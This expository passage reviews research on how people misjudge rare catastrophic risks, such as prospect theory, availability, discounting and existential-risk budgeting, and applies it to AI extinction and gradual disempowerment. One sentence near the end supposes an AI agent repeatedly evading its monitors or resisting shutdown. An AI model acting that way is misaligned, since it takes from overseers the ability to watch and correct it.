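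The two findings are compatible if people sort chances into coarse categories, such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen". A homeowner who puts a flood in the first category buys no insurance, but if she moves it to the second, she may pay more than the insurance is worth. Studies that Trout cites suggest that worried people have a lower threshold for the second category and therefore buy more insurance. The market then splits into people who ignore the risk and people who pay a lot to avoid it, so the average across both groups describes very few of them.

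If the same is true of AI, a moderate average level of concern could come from a small group that thinks about catastrophe constantly and a large group that assumes it won't happen. To distinguish this from mild worry among most people, pollsters would need to look at the distribution of answers and at what each group does.

People also go without insurance for reasons other than thresholds. Some know the average risk accurately but believe that they personally face less of it. Others underestimate the risk because they can't remember an example, an effect called availability. And some expect the government to compensate them after a disaster, so buying nothing may be rational. That last reason can't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, but it could apply to a smaller catastrophe if an AI company expected a bailout.

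Trout applies this research to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Businesses have these biases too, although older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to manage rare risks better. AI is a young industry with many start-ups and confident founders, so Trout expects its managers to worry too little about catastrophe and suggests that insurers could correct this. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and therefore has an interest in that conclusion. The evidence on thresholds and worry comes from hazards like floods, so applying it to AI companies is an inference, though a plausible one.

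### Sure costs and partial protection

A rule that slows AI development brings a predictable loss, while the catastrophe it might prevent is uncertain. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a sure loss only when the loss they risk is one they consider likely, such as an 80% chance of losing $100. If the chance is 5%, it predicts that they will accept the sure loss. When a rule would remove the danger completely, the basic theory therefore makes the strange prediction that pessimists about AI will be more willing to gamble than people who think disaster unlikely.

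A better reason to expect reluctance is that, in practice, no AI law would remove the danger completely. Removing a 5% risk entirely takes away 11 points of decision weight. An equal cut from 20% to 15% takes away only four points, and one from 50% to 45% takes away three. A voter who puts the risk at 20% would therefore undervalue a law that reduced it to 15%, because the remaining risk would feel much the same to her. She might well prefer a law that eliminated a smaller danger.

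The reference point also affects who objects to a rule. A company that already sells an AI model will experience a ban on it as a loss. People who might have benefited from a future model miss out on a gain, which by the 1992 estimates counts for less than half as much as a loss of the same size. The company is therefore likely to fight harder than those people, even if both sides are equally well organised.

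These predictions extend a formula for small money gambles to legislation, so they are only hypotheses about AI policy. Quinnipiac found strong support for safety standards even if they slow development, which is weak evidence against the predictions. But respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and the question didn't specify how much the standards would slow development or reduce risk.

### When nobody knows the odds

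Participants in the 1992 experiment knew the probabilities, whereas experts dispute the probabilities of AI risks. Psychologists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. Tversky and Kahneman describe Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 demonstration that people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls rather than on one with unknown proportions of the two colours.

Dislike of unknown odds should, on its own, make people more careful about AI, because it gives them an extra reason to pay for protection. Insurers seem to behave this way. Trout notes that they charge higher premiums for risks they are less certain about. But Ellsberg's bets offered prizes, and people may treat ambiguous losses differently from ambiguous gains.

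A dispute about the odds can reduce attention in other ways. When one famous scientist is confident that AI will turn out well and another fears the worst, a busy person can pick the estimate that suits her. A legislator can wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen in time. Some people dismiss the estimates altogether. In the comments on *People neglect small probability events*, one person calls human estimates of the end of civilisation practically worthless, because nobody can repeat the experiment and nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. But another commenter argues that AI is the existential risk most in need of research because it is the one people understand least.

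The second commenter has the better argument about research, which is easiest to justify when people know little. Ignorance less clearly justifies an expensive restriction, because the true risk might turn out to be very low.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people often prefer betting on a subject they know well to betting on a chance device with the same odds, even though they can only roughly estimate the probability from what they know. A software engineer may therefore be comfortable acting on a hunch about AI, while a voter who finds the subject baffling may prefer not to act.

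### Learning from quiet years

People often learn about a risk without seeing a number. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that it causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, probably without ever seeing a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to ask whether the effect of rare events on people depends on how they learned about them.

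In one experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between gambles with real money at stake. Half the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons that produced outcomes with those same probabilities, and could press them as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. Each student did three of the six problems.

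In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the options, 64% took the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. Only 28% of those who had learned about the options by pressing buttons did so. The rest took the gamble, although its average loss was slightly larger. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people underweight rare events.

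This is largely because people don't press the buttons very often. The median student made 15 draws per problem, or about seven per button, and seven draws will miss a 10% event nearly half the time. In the experience group, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. Because they had seen too few draws, they could have underestimated the event without misjudging what they saw.

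Later studies found a smaller difference. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was close to zero when both options were risky. When one option was safe, the gap averaged about 20 points and grew as the rare event became rarer.

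AI policy could resemble either of those situations, depending on how people see the alternatives. If they think of regulation as the safe option, they face a choice between safety and a gamble, where the gap is large. But people who fear that slowing down would let China take the lead see two gambles, and the experiments give little reason to expect any gap in that case.

Researchers have also argued over whether sampling error fully explains the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that it does not. Wulff and colleagues agree, although they find that small samples are the largest cause. A gap remained even in studies that practically eliminated sampling error. Reliable statistics would fix the problem if small samples were the only cause, but they may not be enough if people also give less weight to rare events they have learned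 about from experience.

Elke Weber, one of the four researchers behind the Technion experiment, applied the idea to climate change in a 2006 article subtitled *Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)*. She argued that most people know about climate change from scientists' descriptions and have little or no experience of harm they recognise as its result. Worry depends more on experience and feeling than on statistics, so the descriptions alone don't frighten them enough to act. She added that a recent rare event can have too much influence for a while. If she is right, people should be calm for long stretches and alarmed briefly after a rare event.

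A long period without a disaster is a poor guide to the risk of one. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of 20 years without one is 0.99^20, or 82%, so most people who live through those 20 years will not experience one. But the chance of at least one disaster within 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or just under 40%. Someone who ignores risks below 5% would dismiss the yearly figure but take the 50-year figure seriously, although both describe the same risk.

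People can reasonably learn something from years without harm. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of getting through 20 years unharmed would be only 12%, so a clean record of that length is decent evidence against a risk that high. It provides little evidence about smaller risks. The chance of 20 years without harm is 82% if the yearly risk is 1% and 98% if it is 0.1%, so observers could hardly tell those two risks apart from such a record.

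The past record is even less informative for AI. The systems change every year, so a decade of harmless chatbots is weak evidence that later systems will be safe. The record also can't include human extinction, because nobody would survive to observe it, so the absence of extinction so far is little evidence that the risk is low.

Some people who use AI every day, or build it, may be complacent about it, like the doctor who has never seen a seizure. But experience with the technology doesn't always have this effect. Hubinger works at an AI company and gives one of the higher estimates of extinction risk.

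### When feeling crowds out the odds

Strong feelings can produce the opposite error. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or 99% chance of losing $20, or the same chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of a shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half. People seemed to react to the thought of the shock and give little weight to its probability.

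The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when a danger provokes strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to its probability, which he calls probability neglect. They then demand protection from frightening but very unlikely events, and governments may spend a lot on reducing tiny risks. Despite its name, probability neglect normally leads people to pay more attention to an unlikely danger.

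Emotion may be only part of the explanation for the shock result. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but a painful shock has no obvious dollar value to take 1% of, so they may settle on a similar amount for both probabilities. Either explanation would apply to human extinction, which is frightening and hard to value in dollars.

If people react to extinction from AI as they react to electric shocks, their concern should barely change when an expert lowers an estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%. They might also be very worried and still have no opinion about whether the risk is large. A poll that measures only concern can't distinguish this from a considered judgment that the risk is high. If extinction provokes little emotion, the estimate should affect their concern more, and they might well lose interest if it is low.

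The same mechanism may also give vivid harms more weight. A parent who reads about a teenager's death after months of conversations with a chatbot is unlikely to ask what fraction of teenage users come to harm. Gradual disempowerment provokes less dread, so people who warn about it have to argue from its likelihood, which is a harder argument to win.

### Dividing a budget among existential risks

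None of these experiments involved AI. Rottenstreich and Hsee used electric shocks, Hertwig and colleagues used points worth two cents each, and the gambles in the 1992 experiment went no higher than $400. People such as Trout and the forum writers link the results to AI by analogy.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people to divide money among dangers that could each end humanity. They described the dangers only by numbers and never mentioned AI to the participants. The study tested whether participants would spend the budget well, not whether they cared about such risks.

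Spending to reduce catastrophic risks differs from most spending decisions because humanity has to survive every one of the risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate survival chances. Suppose there is a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project is worth more, because it gives an overall survival chance of 9% × 40%, or 3.6%, while the second gives 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. The second looks far more impressive because it adds 40 percentage points rather than five, but it only doubles the chance it improves, while the first more than doubles it.

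Elga and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk with no extra spending, and let a be the amount by which spending the whole budget on that risk would raise it. The ratio s/a, which they call complacency, indicates how relaxed a planner can be about the risk. It is low when the danger is great or when money helps a lot. The best plan is to fund the risk with the lowest ratio first. If the budget allows, the planner continues until that risk's ratio rises to match the next lowest, and then funds both together.

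For example, suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 30% and 60%, and spending the whole budget on either would add 30 percentage points. The ratios are 1 and 2. Many people would split the money, which raises the chances to 45% and 75% and gives an overall survival chance of about 34%. Spending everything on the more dangerous risk makes both chances 60%, for an overall chance of 36%.

In the main experiment, 783 American participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three disasters. They saw the probability of each disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it, and their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened. Each participant did six tasks from a set of 120.

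The participants made two systematic mistakes. First, they divided the money too evenly. Their allocations averaged 1.03 on a measure of spread that gives 1.10 to a perfectly equal three-way split, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. Second, they responded too weakly to how dangerous each risk already was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model to the choices and found that participants gave the existing danger only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Participants did give more money to risks that money could reduce more, and they gave this factor about four fifths of the weight it should have had.

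In a second experiment, better presentation barely changed how people divided the money. One group saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Another group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is almost the answer to the problem. The factors even seemed to confuse people, because 59% of the group that saw them failed a test of whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

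Spreading money around is easier to justify outside the laboratory. The participants knew the exact probabilities, whereas a real government has only disputed estimates, and a mixed portfolio protects it if one estimate is badly wrong. The experiment also left out the diminishing returns of real spending, which favour spreading the money somewhat more.

The second mistake also matters much less when the risks are small. Suppose two catastrophes have probabilities of 10% and 1%. Removing one percentage point from the larger risk raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, and removing one point from the smaller risk raises it by 0.90, so a planner who ignored the difference would lose very little. The mistake is serious when humanity would probably not survive a risk, as was true of many risks in the experiment's tasks. It therefore matters most for people who are already very pessimistic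 about AI or some other danger.

Elga and colleagues suggest that officials choose among complete spending plans instead of comparing projects one at a time. Each plan would include an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Officials would then not have to multiply anything in their heads, though someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

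## How easily remembered examples shape judgments of risk

People who aren't given a probability have to estimate it themselves. One way is to judge by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. This works fairly well for car crashes, which are common and memorable, but less well for events that people know mainly from newspapers and films, or that have never happened.

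### Counting famous names

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and tested it in ten studies. In one, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others heard the names of 19 famous men, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 less famous women.

One group of listeners then wrote down the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another group of 99 people had to say whether the recording contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They seem to have judged how many names there were by how easily they remembered them.

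The lists differed by only one name, so this was an easy mistake to make. The experiment shows which way memory shifts a judgment, but not how much it would shift a judgment about something more important.

### Remembering and imagining

People also use this shortcut when they have to imagine examples instead of remembering them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 Israeli high school students how many different committees of a given size a group of ten people could form. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out. But the students' estimates fell as the committees got bigger. Pairs are easy to imagine, while committees of eight overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart.

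People may judge the likelihood of a seemingly unique event by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. They treat the event as nearly impossible if they can't think of a plausible story, and as likely if one story is especially compelling. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war. Viewers may come away thinking such a war is more likely, although the film has given them no evidence.

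Tversky and Kahneman also suggest that people prefer simple stories, in which one or two obvious things change and everything else stays the same, and that once people have a story in mind, they find it harder to think of others. These suggestions are speculation from the end of the paper, and none of its ten studies tested them. They still matter a lot for AI, because many AI risks have to be imagined.

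### Causes of death and the news

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) examined how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In the first experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes and picked the one they thought killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of each group picked strokes. Suicide was more common than homicide, but about 70% of each group picked homicide.

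In another experiment, the researchers told people that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate how many died from each of the other causes. The averages in this table are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
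| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People made two errors when estimating how many deaths different causes produce. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so that they put even deaths from homicide, a very vivid cause, at less than half the true figure. They also misjudged how the causes compared. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but its average estimate was only a quarter of homicide's. Availability mainly helps to explain this second error. The first could arise simply because people hesitate to write down very large or very small numbers.

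To find the source of the second error, Lichtenstein and colleagues checked 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides and gave them more than 14 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes. The more often the newspaper reported a cause, the more people overestimated it compared with other causes of similar frequency. The correlation was .59 in one group and .56 in another, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation with having known someone who died of the cause was only .19.

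These correlations don't prove that the newspaper misled anyone. Editors may print more about deaths that readers already find gripping, so the drama of those deaths could explain both the coverage and the errors. Participants who were warned to avoid the bias still could not correct their answers.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic studied newspaper coverage in 1979. According to a passage from their study quoted in *Charting Death*, newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases, although diseases killed "almost 1,000 times" as many people. That last figure is probably a mistake, because the death rates in the 1978 study give a ratio of about 92. Even at that lower ratio, newspapers ran nearly 300 times as many articles per homicide as per death from disease.

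The imbalance has lasted. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, analysed 823,406 articles that major American news outlets published between 1999 and 2020. Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* that there was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which is more than 11,000 times as many articles per death. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a terrorist attack can start a war. But readers who use the news to estimate their own chance of dying from each cause will still be badly wrong.

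Isch also found that articles on chronic disease mostly recommended that people change their own behaviour, while those on sensational risks focused more on policy responses. News coverage may therefore affect whether people think the government should deal with a danger, as well as how common they think it is.

### Dread and the unknown

How risky a hazard feels depends on more than how often people think it kills. Starting in the 1970s, Slovic and other psychologists asked people to rate hazards on several scales, an approach known as the psychometric paradigm. They found two broad dimensions in the ratings. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The second, usually called "unknown", is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

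By these definitions, human extinction caused by AI should score high on both the dread and unknown dimensions. Gradual disempowerment should also score high on the unknown dimension, because it is new and its effects would take years to appear, but lower on dread, because it could happen without killing anyone. These scores are inferred from the definitions, and people's actual ratings might differ.

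The evidence for the two-dimensional map is also weaker than its fame suggests. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. The rating scales accounted for about 82% of the differences in perceived risk, but most of that predictive power came from a single dimension close to dread. The second dimension added little more than the third or fourth, and newness was at least as closely tied to the first dimension as to the second. Hussain and colleagues analysed the whole set of risks rather than AI's place in it, but their results suggest that unfamiliarity may be part of what makes a risk frightening.

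*Public health crisis as a stress test* found a similar problem in Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Fatal and catastrophic consequences were always grouped with dread, but for half of these topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. Control is central to many worries about AI, so it may be better to measure it separately than to assume it is part of dread.

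Availability is a theory of how people judge likelihood, and those judgments may have little to do with their attitudes to AI. The survey in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that people's overall view of an AI development was related to the risks and benefits they saw in it, but not significantly to how likely they thought it was. If this is generally true, correcting people's estimates of likelihood may not change their attitudes much.

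### Which way memory pushes judgments about AI

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) suggests that availability could raise or lower people's estimates of AI risk. People may underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody can remember such an event. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI is more dangerous, while a film about friendly robots may reassure them. Repeated headlines about extinction may make the danger seem real whether or not the evidence is good, and repeated advertising may convince people that companies' AI products are safe.

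These predictions come from a literature review by Roy-Stang and Davies, who did not test them but do suggest studies that could. Until someone runs such studies, availability could explain public fear of AI, because people remember films about it, and could equally explain public calm, because people have no memory of a human extinction. The explanation is of little use without some measure of how strong each effect is.

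The distinction between remembering and imagining may partly explain why few Americans bring up extinction on their own in polls, but most say they are concerned when a pollster raises it. People may have no memories to prompt the thought but still picture the event easily once somebody mentions it. Respondents who were just being agreeable would give the same answers, though, so we can't tell from the polls whether this explanation is right.

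*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American voters and AI experts rated 18 large-scale AI risks. The two groups broadly agreed on how the risks compared with each other, but voters thought them more likely than experts did. Voters were also more worried than experts about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, relative to the other risks. Availability could explain this, since decades of news reports and films have made terrorism easy to remember, but the two groups may also simply disagree about terrorists. The experts' ratings aren't a neutral standard, because experts also draw on memories, perhaps of systems that failed harmlessly in the laboratory.

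Slow structural change is harder to remember and to imagine. Hardly anyone has lived in a society where people lost their influence because the economy stopped needing them, though the citizens of rentier states have perhaps come closest. No familiar film shows it, and the story is difficult to tell because firms, voters, governments and AI systems all change at once and affect one another. If Tversky and Kahneman are right that people stick to stories in which only one or two things change, they will rarely think of this one on their own. Already having a robot uprising in mind may also make people less likely to look for another picture of an AI disaster.

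Job loss is an exception. Many people remember a factory closing or a parent being laid off, and the story is short.

Experience can also limit how large a disaster people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, whose 1962 study of people living on flood plains found that the worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. Roy-Stang and Davies expect a similar habit among AI developers. A team that knows of a few obvious harms may set its safety goals around those and overlook harms that nobody has seen yet. They propose listing many possible risks before choosing which ones to work on. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the team still has to think of the unfamiliar risks to list them.

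### An experiment with vivid stories

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post, describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The researchers wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. They gave one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

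Every story raised concern, and the stories about individuals raised it more. This is consistent with earlier research on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to respond more strongly to one person than to a large group.

The post's main text describes the stories about individuals as more vivid than the statistical ones, but a chart caption describes them as less vivid. The caption is almost certainly a mistake. The researchers coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the effect on concern was −0.06, so concern was lower after the statistical stories. About two thirds of that effect, −0.04, came through vividness. Since that number is also negative, the statistical stories must have been less vivid, unless vivid stories make people less concerned.

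The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that vividness fully explains the effect of an individual victim. They varied the type of victim and then asked readers how vivid the story was, so readers upset by a story for some other reason might also have called it vivid. The effect was also small, and the experiment measured concern, not how likely people thought the harm was. It therefore supports the advice to tell vivid stories better than it supports availability as the reason the advice works.

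One result bears on the difference between remembering and imagining. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports, but this one was imagined and set in the future. Evidently, a harm doesn't have to be real for people to find it compelling, as long as they can picture a victim. But a nerve agent is more frightening than a deepfake, so the subject may have mattered as much as the way the story was told.

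### How one story can lead to a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a striking story can spread widely enough to change the law. Some people know little about a risk, so they sensibly take their lead from what others seem to believe, which is called an informational cascade. Others have doubts but keep quiet or go along to avoid disapproval, which is called a reputational cascade. As both groups add to the talk about the risk, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade. Activists, companies or officials who try to start one are called availability entrepreneurs, whether their motives are selfish or not.

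Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local board of education for $1. The site became a school and a playground, with houses around it. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed, and the local press began to report residents' fears for their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered them no threat.

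In June 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and started going door to door with a petition. In August the state health commissioner and President Jimmy Carter each declared an emergency. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Scientists soon began to say that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarm risked being accused of a cover-up.

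In May 1980 the New York Times reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. The EPA's reviewers had not yet checked the study, and other scientists later discredited it. That month, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

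Kuran and Sunstein regard this as an expensive error, because later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. Their case against the panic is stronger than their case against the law. The EPA was already drafting a law on waste sites before the story became national news, so the publicity may do more to explain when Congress acted than why it had a proposal to consider. Superfund also covered sites across the country, and a reassuring result at Love Canal is weak evidence that the others were safe. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes do good by forcing people to discuss a problem they have long ignored.

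The response to deaths linked to chatbots looks like a cascade, but to call it one, we would need evidence that people were copying each other's beliefs or hiding their doubts. Legislators might have looked at the cases and found them convincing.

The idea of a cascade can also be used to dismiss people. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is far-fetched could call the worry a cascade among a small group of researchers who all read each other, and Kuran and Sunstein do say that cascades can stay within a circle of activists. A worried researcher could answer that employees of AI companies have good reasons to keep their fears to themselves. Either might be right, but each would need to show how people came to hold their beliefs.

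Roy-Stang and Davies use "availability cascade" as another name for the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a statement because they have heard it many times. Their definition leaves out people who never believed the statement but kept quiet. A reminder to check whether a claim is true might help someone persuaded by repetition, but it won't help someone who already doubts the claim and is afraid to say so.

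A slow risk can gain attention through a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem. At Love Canal, the chemicals lay in the ground for more than 20 years before the overflow gave the press something to report. A slow AI risk could gain attention in the same way. For example, if an AI system failed and a government found that it no longer had the staff to do the work by hand, gradual disempowerment would become much easier to explain. Such an event might not come early enough to be useful.

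### When memory is a fair guide

People do have some ability to judge risk, and the examples they remember can help. Tversky and Kahneman call availability a valid clue because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. In the study of causes of death, people could generally tell which of two causes killed more people when it killed at least twice as many as the other. Kuran and Sunstein add that someone without time to look up statistics may do best to rely on whatever incidents she can remember.

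This defence works when an event has happened many times and people have come across a reasonably fair sample of cases. Newspapers can bias the sample, as they did with homicide and diabetes. Nobody has a case of human extinction to remember, however likely or unlikely it is, so ease of recall cannot indicate its probability. How easily people can imagine extinction is no substitute, because that depends on what screenwriters and novelists have chosen to write about.

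A unique event is easier to judge when we can think of similar cases. A couple can divorce for the first time only once, but we can ask how many similar couples have split up. Extinction has no comparable cases, at least among humans, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation has only loose parallels.

Some steps towards a catastrophe can happen more than once. An AI agent might evade its monitors or resist being shut down many times without doing lasting harm, and people who remember those incidents would have a fair idea of how common they are. But they still couldn't tell from memory how often such an incident would end in extinction.

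## How delay and gradual change lower concern

People cannot remember a future harm, and they may care less about it because it is in the future (economists call this discounting). They may also misjudge how soon a harm will arrive, or fail to notice one that is already building up. Most of the evidence on these mistakes comes from studies of money, health, climate and fish stocks, so applying it to AI takes some care.

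### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, a harm loses the same percentage of its weight with each year of delay. If r is the yearly discount rate, a harm of size A that arrives in t years has a present weight of:

A / (1 + r)^t

Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. The constant k sets how steep the fall is:

A / (1 + kt)

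The table compares a harm of size 100 in 5 years and in 30 years, with r at 10% and k at 0.12.

| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| 30 years | 5.7 | 21.7 |

The two discounters give the nearer harm almost the same weight, but the hyperbolic one gives the later harm nearly four times as much weight as the other does. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore a poor explanation for indifference to the far future, though it better explains why people put things off.

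A government could prevent the harm by paying 70 five years before it is due. Thirty years before the harm, the hyperbolic discounter gives that payment a weight of 17.5 and the harm a weight of 21.7, so she wants the government to pay when the time comes. When the payment is due, she gives it its full weight of 70 and the harm only 62.5, so she changes her mind. The exponential discounter would refuse both times. A legislator who discounts hyperbolically can therefore sincerely support strict AI rules for the 2040s but vote against them when that decade arrives.

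People seem to discount lives in roughly this way. Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households for a 1994 study of life-saving programmes. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. Those answers imply a yearly discount rate of 7.4% over 25 years and 3.9% over 100 years, a decline consistent with the hyperbolic formula.

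In *Discounting Future Green* (2009), Hardisty and Weber offered people hypothetical gains and losses of money, health and environmental quality, either immediately or after one or ten years. Participants discounted losses less than gains, and health losses least of all. A deadly AI disaster would be a loss of health on a huge scale, so people may discount it less than they would a delayed payment.

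### Later, or less certain?

Someone might give less weight to a harm in 2056 because she cares less about people living then, or because she doubts the harm will happen. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is ethically indefensible. Giving a harm less weight because it may not happen is much easier to defend.

If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody finds a lasting solution to a danger, the chance that the danger still exists is 86% after five years and 40% after 30. A person who cares equally about every generation should therefore give the later harm less weight, and she will appear to have a discount rate of about 3%. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a person who doesn't know the yearly chance that a future outcome will fail to happen can end up discounting it hyperbolically, even with no impatience.

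Some of the apparent discounting of future lives is probably doubt that the future deaths will happen. When Cropper and colleagues asked people why they always chose to save lives now, some said that technology would provide another way to save the future victims. Shane Frederick reported in 2003 that other ways of asking about future lives produced much weaker discounting, or none.

If AI systems become more capable each year, a catastrophe in any one year could be more likely in the 2030s than now, so people don't necessarily have more reason to doubt a risk that is further away. They can also count the same reason for doubt twice. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should already have allowed for the possibility that people solve the problem in time, but a listener might accept the 10% and then lower it because "they'll think of something."

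### Psychological distance

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people picture distant events more abstractly. Events can be distant in time or space, because they happen to people unlike us, or because they are hypothetical. People might think of a dinner party next year as a chance to see friends, but think about shopping and parking if the party is tomorrow. Extinction from AI seems distant in at least two of these ways, so campaigners might hope to raise concern by making it feel closer.

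Climate campaigners hoped that making climate change feel closer would raise concern, and early research gave this some support. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 1,822 people in Britain for *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012) and found that those who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects on developing countries, far from Britain, were also more willing to act. And a survey can't show whether feeling closer caused the concern, since worried people may come to see a danger as close.

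Schuldt, Rickard and Yang reported in 2018 that they had experimentally made climate change feel closer without increasing support for climate policy. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), a review by Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, found that most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby, and that experiments which made it feel closer mostly did not increase action.

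The theory has also received only mixed support outside climate research. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) repeated experiments on whether people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant. Social distance had the effect that the theory's supporters had reported, but distance in time had no systematic effect. Nearness may sometimes matter, but there is little reason to be confident that making the danger feel close will win support for AI policy.

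### Telling people an earlier date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this directly for AI in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 US adults, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Some read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from nursing to software engineering, with its arrival dated to 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date.

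*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a UC Merced paper, reports in its abstract that forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups who read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. According to a UC Merced press release, the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The abstract is the better guide, and the press release also reports no meaningful change in policy views.

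Surprisingly, the 2060 forecast made people worry more about job loss within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. Menon and Zhang suspect that many readers didn't believe the earlier date. This is plausible, because people in March 2024 could see that their offices had hardly changed and conclude that the experts were exaggerating.

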